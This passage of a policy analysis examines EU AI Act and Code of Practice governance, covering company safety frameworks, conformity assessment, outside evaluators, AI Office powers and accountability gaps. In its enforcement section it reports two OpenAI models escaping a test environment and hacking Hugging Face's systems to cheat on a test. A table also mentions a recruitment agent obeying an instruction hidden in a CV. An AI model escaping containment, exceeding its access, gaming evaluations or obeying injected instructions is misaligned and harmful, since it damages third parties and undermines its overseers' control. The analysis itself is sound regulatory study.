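### Disagreement, different products or laxity

Several groups have compared these policies, but the comparisons go out of date quickly because the companies keep revising them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and finds that their policies share components such as capability thresholds that require new safeguards. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both of which have since been replaced.

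In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared how company policies and Measure 4.1 of the Code set a risk tolerance. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, included eight companies but listed frameworks for only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At least three of the five versions are now out of date. The comparison is still a useful guide to Google DeepMind's framework, because the 2026 update mainly added lower levels and stronger security. It is much less useful for Anthropic's, because the rewrite changed the company's commitments.

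*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (October 2025), a memo by an Oxford-led group, instead compares company frameworks with international standards for risk management. The group included people from standards bodies and AI safety organisations. The memo predates the separate legal frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, where one would most expect such standards to have an influence. OpenAI now names two of them, ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, among its sources.

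The harshest verdict comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examined five company documents and judged that they fall below the basic expectations for risk assessment in mature fields. MIRI added that those fields face smaller disasters and assess systems that cannot interfere with the assessment. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents it examined date from December 2023 to March 2025, and all three companies have since replaced them.

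The criticism still applies to the missing limits on probability. The frameworks have none for biological or cyber risk, whereas aviation has them for critical functions. However, AI companies are not necessarily unusually lax just because they set their own criteria. Medical device makers also set many of theirs, though within limits set by others.

Some of the variation looks like honest disagreement. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a threshold, and careful experts could choose different baselines or kinds of attacker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both call their work on harmful manipulation exploratory, but Google DeepMind has written a provisional critical level, while OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release. OpenAI's public summary contains no tiers for this risk, although the Code requires them.

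Differences between the companies' products explain only some of the differences between their criteria. A company that lets anyone download its models cannot rely on monitoring or blocking users, so it needs different criteria from a company that keeps its models on its own servers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to general-purpose models that can answer the same question about a pathogen, so their products do not explain why one company considers only the creation of a weapon and another also considers its use.

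A desire for looser rules would explain the clauses about rivals and the removal of Anthropic's numerical buffer, both of which make release easier. But a company that wanted only more freedom would have had little reason to make some of the other changes. In 2026 Google DeepMind added earlier warning levels and raised its security standard, and Anthropic introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Commercial pressure may still have shaped the choices that mattered most for release dates.

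The published texts can weaken the explanation based on products, but they are not enough to distinguish honest disagreement from laxity, because a cautious scientist and a company in a hurry might both write a vague threshold. The history of a company's decisions would be better evidence. Disagreement would be the more likely explanation if the company moved its thresholds mainly after new findings about the tests, and in both directions. Laxity would be more likely if it raised them whenever a finished model was about to cross them. Checking this would require comparing the dated test scores with the unpublished thresholds.

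## Who checks the provider's judgement

Companies that sign the Code must give the AI Office both their test scores and their unpublished thresholds, so the Office can compare the two. But frontier models don't need an authority's approval before release, and most high-risk systems will also go on sale without an outside check. The authorities' powers to overrule a provider matter mainly after release.

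### Conformity assessment

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment alone for every Annex III system except biometric ones. Company B checks its quality management against the Act, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the CV software meets the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. The team that accepted a three-point gap between groups of applicants may also declare the software compliant. Authorities can ask for the documentation later, but company B does not have to send it to anyone before the first sale.

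A stricter rule applies to biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Their provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. If the risk management standard is late again and the Commission writes no specifications, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body in December 2027. Company B, by contrast, may assess itself even if no standard exists and it has invented its own method. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III systems without new legislation.

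For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements. Such a system counts as high-risk only if its product needs an independent check, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) clarified that this does not always require a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

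A notified body can inspect the documentation, run tests and refuse a certificate. It can also reject an acceptance criterion that the manufacturer cannot support with evidence.

| | Who checks before release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| CV software and most other Annex III systems | The provider | The provider |
| Biometric systems, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Whoever does the assessment |
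| Biometric systems, standards not fully applied | A notified body | The notified body |
| AI in Annex I products | Depends on the product law | The notified body, if one is involved |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk, under the Code | The provider and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | The provider |

### The Model Report

Company A writes a Model Report for its language model, which does not go through a conformity assessment. Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter requires the report to have a part headed "reasons for proceeding". This part must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and explain how the company reached its decision.

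The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This description may be the most useful part for a regulator. If company A writes that its justification fails once users with ordinary tools can get the model to complete more than 50% of the hacking tasks, a researcher with access to the model and the tasks can check whether that has happened. If it has, company A would have to update the report. But company A chooses the conditions, and it could word them so loosely that no event would clearly meet them.

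The report includes the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five transcripts are too few to confirm a score of 38%, but a reader can use them to spot a bad test, for example if the model failed because a tool crashed or because it refused the task.

The timing is much less favourable to the regulator. Company A must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, which may mean the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require company A to wait for a reply. An official who finds the company's margin too narrow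 may therefore be asking for changes to a model that people already use.

Even so, the AI Office receives a signatory's reasoning without asking for it, but a national authority may never see company B's reasoning unless a complaint or an inspection leads it to request the file.

### Outside evaluators

The Code's main external check before release is testing by independent evaluators. Company A must have them test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The second is for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses the second exception must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which should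 mean a wider safety margin.

Suppose company A scores its model at 38% on the hacking tasks, while outside evaluators score it at 44%. Both results stay below the 50% tier after adding a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 10 points, company A's result rises to 48%, which still permits release as planned, but the evaluators' result rises to 54%, which does not. The Code has no rule for choosing between the two scores. However, company A would struggle to defend the lower one, because the Code requires it to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's abilities, and the evaluators have shown that better methods exist.

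The evaluators measure the model but do not decide whether its risks are acceptable, and they have no veto. Company A must attach their reports where confidentiality allows and explain whether and how their input affected its decision.

Independence is hard to secure when the company selects the evaluator. The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but does not specify how much income from one client creates dependence. The AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records positive feedback as well as questions and concerns. A public score would also make it harder for a company to abuse the second exception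 by claiming that nobody qualified was available.

The AI Office is also considering "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invited experts to a January workshop on the subject. Embedded evaluators could examine internal models, incident records and logs that a test through the public interface would miss, but after a year among a company's staff they may come to see risks as the staff do. The open questions include when a company may delay or redact evaluators' findings and whether evaluators need a cooling-off period between jobs.

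After release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. These evaluators could publicly contradict a company's claims without waiting for the AI Office.

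### Responsibility inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities. Someone must own the risks and manage them, someone must support and monitor that work, someone must oversee it, and someone must give the overseers assurance that it is adequate. A company meets the measure if, in a way that suits its risks, it follows a model arrangement:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management.
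- Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and has no responsibility for that core business.
- An internal audit function, with outside help where appropriate, reports to the board on whether the process works.

The separation matters most when a launch is near. Under this arrangement, the head of research who wants to release company A's model cannot also be the executive monitoring whether the margin is wide enough. But both work for company A and may own its shares. A company may also choose a different arrangement if it defines and allocates the responsibilities clearly.

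Measure 8.1 is open to interpretation. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on this measure because it most needs clarification, and provides a checklist for companies. The high-risk rules are less specific about how a company should be organised. Article 17 requires company B to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, but it does not require anyone independent of the sales or development teams to monitor the risks.

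### Presumption and reliance

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, a provider may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with its duties under that Article until a harmonised standard for them exists. The next sentence gives a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, to the extent that the standards cover those duties. An EU law expert in LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) wrote that following a code also gives a provider this presumption, and CSET and Papadatos shared that view. The wording does not support it, because the legislators would have had no reason to use different words if codes had the same effect.

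The European Parliament and the Council of the EU confirmed this reading in the recitals to the 2026 amendment. They refer there to reliance on codes under Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, but evidently mean Article 55(2).

The difference affects who has to prove what. If company B follows a cited standard and an authority doubts its testing, the authority has to show where the testing falls short. If the AI Office doubts company A's testing, company A has to persuade the AI Office, although following the Code counts in its favour.

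However, the presumption may give providers less protection on acceptable risk than it seems to. The draft risk management standard sets no acceptable levels, so an authority could agree that company B used the right method to choose its criterion and still dispute the three-point gap.

Providers that sign the Code have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

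A company that does not sign the Code, such as Meta, has the same duties under Article 55 but must prove its compliance in another way. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information. Meta could argue that it needs no risk tiers because it controls risk in some other way, but it would have to explain how it decides that its mitigation is enough.

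Until July 2026, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU (the Future of Life Institute reproduces the earlier wording). The Act did not specify what this would mean for companies that had not signed. The 2026 amendment removed the power, on the grounds that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval.

The amended Article 56 still allows the Commission to write common rules for model providers if it finds a code inadequate. But the Commission judged the 2025 Code adequate in August 2025. It would have to reverse that assessment before it could use Article 56 to impose common rules on Meta, and the reversal would also create uncertainty for the companies that signed the Code.

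This weak legal effect fits the history of codes in the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed imposing untested norms on "foundation models" and proposed mandatory self-regulation instead. Codes of practice entered the text during the closed negotiations, apparently as a result.

### When a compliant system is still too risky

After a high-risk system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it. Under stricter conditions, they can also demand the source code. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that company B's software presents a risk, it evaluates the software under Article 79. If it finds a breach, such as company B's failure to make a feasible redesign, it orders corrective action. If company B does not respond, the authority can restrict or ban the software.

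Article 82, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 82* page, covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority consults the national body that protects fundamental rights and then requires the provider to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. It cannot use a presumption of conformity as a defence, because the article applies even when the authority agrees that the system complies.

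Every system presents some risk, so "risk" must have a narrower meaning here. Article 79 uses the definition from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable". An authority applying Article 82 therefore has to decide for itself what is acceptable. It could tell company B that a gap of three points is too large even if company B had followed Article 9 exactly.

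A system can satisfy Article 9, which requires an acceptable residual risk, and still be unacceptably risky, because the provider makes the first judgement and the article excludes some risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. Other risks come to light only once people use the system.

After consulting the countries and companies concerned, the European Commission decides whether the national authority's measure is justified and can propose a different one. This should prevent the EU's 27 countries from enforcing different levels of acceptable bias, though the only deadline for the decision is "without undue delay". No authority has yet had reason to use Article 82, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

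### The AI Office's powers over models

The procedure for AI systems that present a risk does not cover general-purpose models. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits it to high-risk systems, systems used for banned practices and systems that break the transparency rules. For models, the Act gives the Commission separate powers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
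2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or to the source code. It may use this power when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
3. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider mitigate a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
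4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93.

The AI Office can use these powers to replace a provider's view of acceptable risk with its own. Suppose it thinks company A's 5-point margin should be 15 points. It could argue that the 5-point margin breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk, and fine the company. Company A would reply that it followed the Code, which sets no minimum margin. The AI Office would then have to show that 5 points was not "appropriate", perhaps by pointing to the sampling error.

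Alternatively, the Commission could test the model itself. Article 93 allows it to request mitigation if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It does not have to prove a breach first, so this power resembles the one in Article 82. But it has to produce evidence about a model that company A knows far better, and by then company A may have released a successor.

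Article 93, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives, but oddly omits Article 55, which covers systemic risk. For systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation after an evaluation, restrict the model or impose a fine, but it has no explicit power to tell a provider to comply with Article 55.

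If company A makes its own recruitment tool, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the tool, including those in Article 82. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office could therefore require changes to the tool if it considers the tool too risky, even if the tool complies with the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

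In both regimes, a provider can challenge the authority's decision in court, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change a Commission fine.

These powers are unusual internationally. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. None of the 19 legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the evaluation bodies in the study lack the power to act on what they find.

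### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the supervision before August very cooperative. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", but *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that providers can be fined just for refusing such a request.

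The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for a dedicated whistleblower channel. An engineer who knows that company A narrowed its margin to meet a launch date can now tell the regulator directly.

The most serious known incident happened shortly before the powers took effect. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of its kind. The incident also shows that a model can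 do harm during testing, before its Model Report is due, which limits what checks tied to release can prevent.

OpenAI confirmed the attack publicly. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code does not require publication of these reports, so readers cannot tell from OpenAI's statement whether the AI Office first heard of the attack from the company or from the news.

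The legal definition leaves some room for argument about whether the attack was reportable. Under the Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention hacking, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions take priority. But the Code sets a reporting deadline specifically for cyberattacks, which would have little purpose if a signatory could treat cyberattacks as outside the duty to report.

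In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about numbers suggests that the companies' reports had not given the Commission complete information, although regulators also ask questions to check answers they already have.

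All publicly known steps against model providers are requests for information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

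That capacity depends largely on staff. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. A year earlier, the chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The 2026 amendment requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no number, and it gives the office many AI systems to supervise in addition to its existing work.

Checking a provider's judgement by testing its model would take one team roughly 80 business days, if it tested for the four specified risks in turn and spent 20 days on each, the Code's usual minimum for an evaluation. The chairs expected 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic risk rules. Testing one model a year from each of ten providers would take about 800 team-days, or the full-time work of three to four teams. A unit of 36 might manage that if it did little else, but many frontier developers release more than one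 model a year.

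## Risks for which no one has to answer

The AI Office may lack the staff to test every provider's judgement about whether its risks are acceptable, but it can at least demand to see that judgement. For some risks, the law does not require anyone to make such a judgement, so no authority can demand one.

### What counts as an accountability gap

An accountability gap is a foreseeable harm for which no actor must justify accepting the risk to someone able to sanction it. The definition has three conditions:

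- The harm must be foreseeable, because nobody can justify accepting a risk that no careful developer could have predicted.
- Nobody has a duty to justify accepting the risk. A duty to do so on request is enough to prevent a gap. Once Article 9 applies, company B will have to keep a file on the bias in its CV software, so that bias will not be a gap even if no authority ever asks for the file.
- The person who receives the justification must be able to impose a penalty or stop the product. A company that defends its choices only in a blog post answers to nobody in this sense.

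A company that chooses too narrow a safety margin still has to defend that margin to the AI Office, so its bad judgement does not create a risk for which no one has to answer.

Laws other than the AI Act can also close a gap, for instance if an employer has to justify its hiring practices to a court. Product liability compensates people but does not close a gap by itself, because a manufacturer pays for a defect whether or not its judgement was reasonable. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial harm.

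### Systems that providers declare not high-risk

A provider can take a system on the Annex III list out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions, at least one of which must apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

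Suppose company B also sells a small tool that copies degrees, job titles and dates from CVs into a table. It often fails to recognise foreign degrees and leaves the field blank. A recruiter who filters the table for graduates will not see the applicants whose degrees are missing. The harm is foreseeable, and company B could plausibly claim that copying data is a narrow procedural task.

Company B still has to answer for that claim. It must document its assessment before the first sale, register the tool and give the assessment to national authorities on request. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts the claim can evaluate the tool and order company B to meet the high-risk requirements. The authority can also fine the company for misclassifying the tool to avoid those requirements.

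The exemption still requires justification, but much less than Article 9 does. Company B only has to argue that the risk is not "significant", a term the Act does not define. It does not have to set a pass mark for its tests or reduce the errors as far as technically feasible.

The Commission wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The law firm Cooley reports that the legislators rejected the idea and simplified the procedure instead. Under their 2026 amendment, the register entry no longer includes the provider's short summary of its reasons for treating the system as exempt or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public can still see which condition company B relied on for its tool, but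 only an authority can find out company B's reasons for relying on it.

The best defence of the exemption is that it is deliberate. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, some tasks are so narrow that they pose only limited risks, even in a sensitive field. This reasoning is convincing for software that converts file formats. The Act also excludes the most worrying systems, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Company B therefore could not use the exemption for software that ranks applicants.

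The boundary is still uncertain. The Commission was due to issue guidelines on it by 2 February 2026, but published only a draft, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, though authorities will probably start from them.

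A provider can also avoid the paperwork. The duty to document applies to a provider that accepts its system is on the list but claims the exemption. A company that markets a general office assistant and never mentions recruitment has nothing to document or register. If a customer then uses the assistant to sort applicants, the responsibility moves to the customer.

### Systems on sale before the rules apply

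The exemption for systems already on the market creates a clearer gap. Company B never has to judge the residual risk of CV software it first sells in November 2027, although the harm is just as foreseeable as for a competitor that starts selling a month later.

The exemption also covers more than Article 9. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of such systems only if the design changes significantly. Read literally, this also removes the authorities' power under Article 82 to act against a system that complies with the Act but is still too risky. The ban on certain practices still applies, but it does not cover CV screening.

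Other laws fill part of the gap. An employer whose software disadvantages women may have to justify its use to a court. Under data protection law, the employer must usually assess the effects on applicants before using software to evaluate them systematically. But these duties fall on the employer, which typically cannot inspect the software, and Company B does not have to disclose how much bias it accepted.

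Software also changes constantly, and it is hard to tell when it has become a different product. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has no auditable test of its own for when two systems count as the same. In one example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

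Company B could have the same dispute if it replaced the language model inside its software with a newer one. The recital on the exemption does not settle it. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant change" ends it. Most software updates fall between the two.

The rule may even discourage improvements. If company B found a way to halve the bias by redesigning its software, it could lose the exemption and have to meet all the high-risk requirements. It would face no new obligations under the Act if it left the bias alone.

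The legislators left this gap deliberately, to give providers enough time, and it would be harsh to outlaw a product that was legal when its maker designed it. But under EU product law, the rules that apply to a unit normally depend on the date that unit goes on the market. The 2026 amendment is more lenient because it goes by the date of the first unit. The case for this leniency is weak for software, since a provider has no stock of finished goods to sell off.

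### A biology model outside the definition

The rules for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they do not cover a specialised model even if it is dangerous. The best-studied example is ESM3, a protein model made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Scientists can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature. The smallest of the three versions, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), is free to download. The two larger versions run on the company's servers behind safety filters.

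In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier, including designing the pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and untested. Other researchers they cite expect today's biological tools to add little to the real danger, partly because an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and skill.

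The legal obstacle is that a general-purpose model must show "significant generality". ESM3 performs many tasks, but they all concern proteins. A recital supports including ESM3 by treating models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support excluding it. Their indicative test requires more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's reason is that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It gives models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose.

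The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and the criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, but the criteria apply only to models that are already general-purpose, such as a language model that can also read genetic sequences. They therefore do not show that the legislators wanted to cover a model that handles only proteins.

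Qureshi and colleagues' figure for ESM3's training should also be corrected. They attribute about 10^24 operations to the smallest version, which would put it well above the Commission's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the pieces of data a model processes) and then by six. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21. Their figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The smallest version, which is freely available, therefore probably fails both parts of the Commission's test. Removing the language requirement, as they suggest, would not be enough to cover this version, which is the easiest to misuse.

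If harm from the protein-design model ESM3 is foreseeable, the rules leave an accountability gap. Its provider has no duties under Article 55, designing proteins is not a high-risk use under Annex III, and the EU's export controls do not list biological models. Breadth is a poor measure of danger, because a narrow model can be very good at one dangerous task. The Commission could still defend excluding such models as a deliberate choice, since the rules are meant for general-purpose models and a heavy burden could slow vaccine research.

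The most direct remedy that Qureshi and colleagues discuss is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. An amendment would take years, but in the meantime the Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly, since its guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can settle the term's meaning.

### Models in use before release

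Frontier companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months. Anthropic also used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before release. The most worrying use is in AI research, because a model that helps to design its successors could pass on flaws that people no longer notice. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded.

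Whether the Act covers internal use is an open question. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a company that built a recruitment tool for its own staff in the EU would need to meet the high-risk rules. An internal research agent is also an AI system, but research is not on the list of high-risk uses.

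There are arguments for and against covering the model itself. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market if its provider uses it in its own systems. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Company A's research agent is arguably essential, because it helps build the next model the company will sell. But Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Pistillo regards these exclusions as the main objections to covering internal use.

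The Code partly fills the gap. It refers to the entire life of a model and lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A signatory also has to judge the risks acceptable during development, but it does not have to send the AI Office the Model Report until the model goes on the market. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, the AI Office may not receive the justification until those six months have passed. If the company never releases the model, it may never have to send the report.

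In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. A thief could also steal a model before its release. Both risks weaken the argument that outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. Defenders of this arrangement could still argue that the Act deliberately leaves research alone.

The better reply is that another regulator covers part of the risk. California requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek fines. This law meets the definition's conditions for catastrophic risks from the models it covers, so for those risks the gap exists only in EU law. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

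### Fundamental rights in the Code

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the Code covers such harm much less thoroughly than weapons or cyberattacks. None of the four risks every signatory must assess concerns discrimination or privacy. Of the four, harmful manipulation comes closest, because it can interfere with elections and freedom of thought.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix to the Code lists risks to fundamental rights as one of five types to consider. The company then decides whether any of these risks is systemic. If it decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it does not have to set acceptance criteria for discrimination. It must still describe its search in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object if the search was superficial.

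The company would have a good legal argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older and smaller models also discriminate. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the definition for this reason and argues that a risk can be systemic because many organisations depend on the same model, however advanced it is. If a widely used language model is biased, the same bias can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

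Checking each product separately can miss this harm. Suppose a suitable person applies to five employers, and each uses software that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable people. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is one in 100,000. If all five products run on the same model and make the same mistakes, it could be as high as one in ten. Each product's error rate is the same in both cases, so each provider could reasonably accept its own risk.

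No one clearly has to justify the shared risk. A software provider can argue that Article 9 leaves out risks the provider cannot reasonably reduce, and it does not control what its competitors use. The model's provider can argue that the risk is not systemic. Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which expressly lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the systemic risks that very large platforms must address. But that duty applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

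The strongest counterargument is that discrimination belongs with the high-risk rules. A language model has no selection rate until someone gives it applicants and a job description, so company A cannot measure the bias of every product its customers might build. That justifies making company B responsible for its own software, but no provider can detect correlated errors by testing its own product alone. Company A is better placed to look for them, because it knows which customers use its model and could test it on several common hiring tasks.

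### A recruitment agent built on a frontier model

Both sets of rules apply when a small firm builds a high-risk system on another company's model. Suppose company B, with 20 employees, replaces its CV software with an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. The agent runs on company A's frontier model. It searches for candidates, writes to them, interviews them by chat and sends the supermarket chain a ranked shortlist.

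The agent is high-risk because it recruits people, and it does not qualify for the exemption because it profiles them. Company B cannot avoid this result by presenting the agent as a collection of narrow tasks. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, linked actions are assessed together under the Commission's draft if they serve a high-risk purpose.

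Three companies now share the risks:

| Risk | Who must assess it | Whom that company can blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks one group of applicants too low | Company B | Company A, for a biased model |
| An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent obeys it | Company B | Company A, for a model that is easy to trick |
| Recruiters approve every shortlist without reading it | Company B, as foreseeable misuse; the supermarket chain, which must provide human oversight | Each other |
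| Someone uses the model behind the agent for a large cyberattack | Company A | Company B, for poor access controls |
| Every product built on the model rejects the same people | Nobody clearly | The providers of the other products, or company A |

In the first four cases, a company cannot avoid its duty by blaming another company. If the agent is biased, a national authority can hold company B responsible even if the bias came from company A's training data. If company B cannot remove the bias, it has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, switch to another model or stop selling the agent. The supermarket chain has to follow the instructions and supervise the agent, but as a private retailer it does not need to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires mainly of public bodies.

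#### What company A must tell company B

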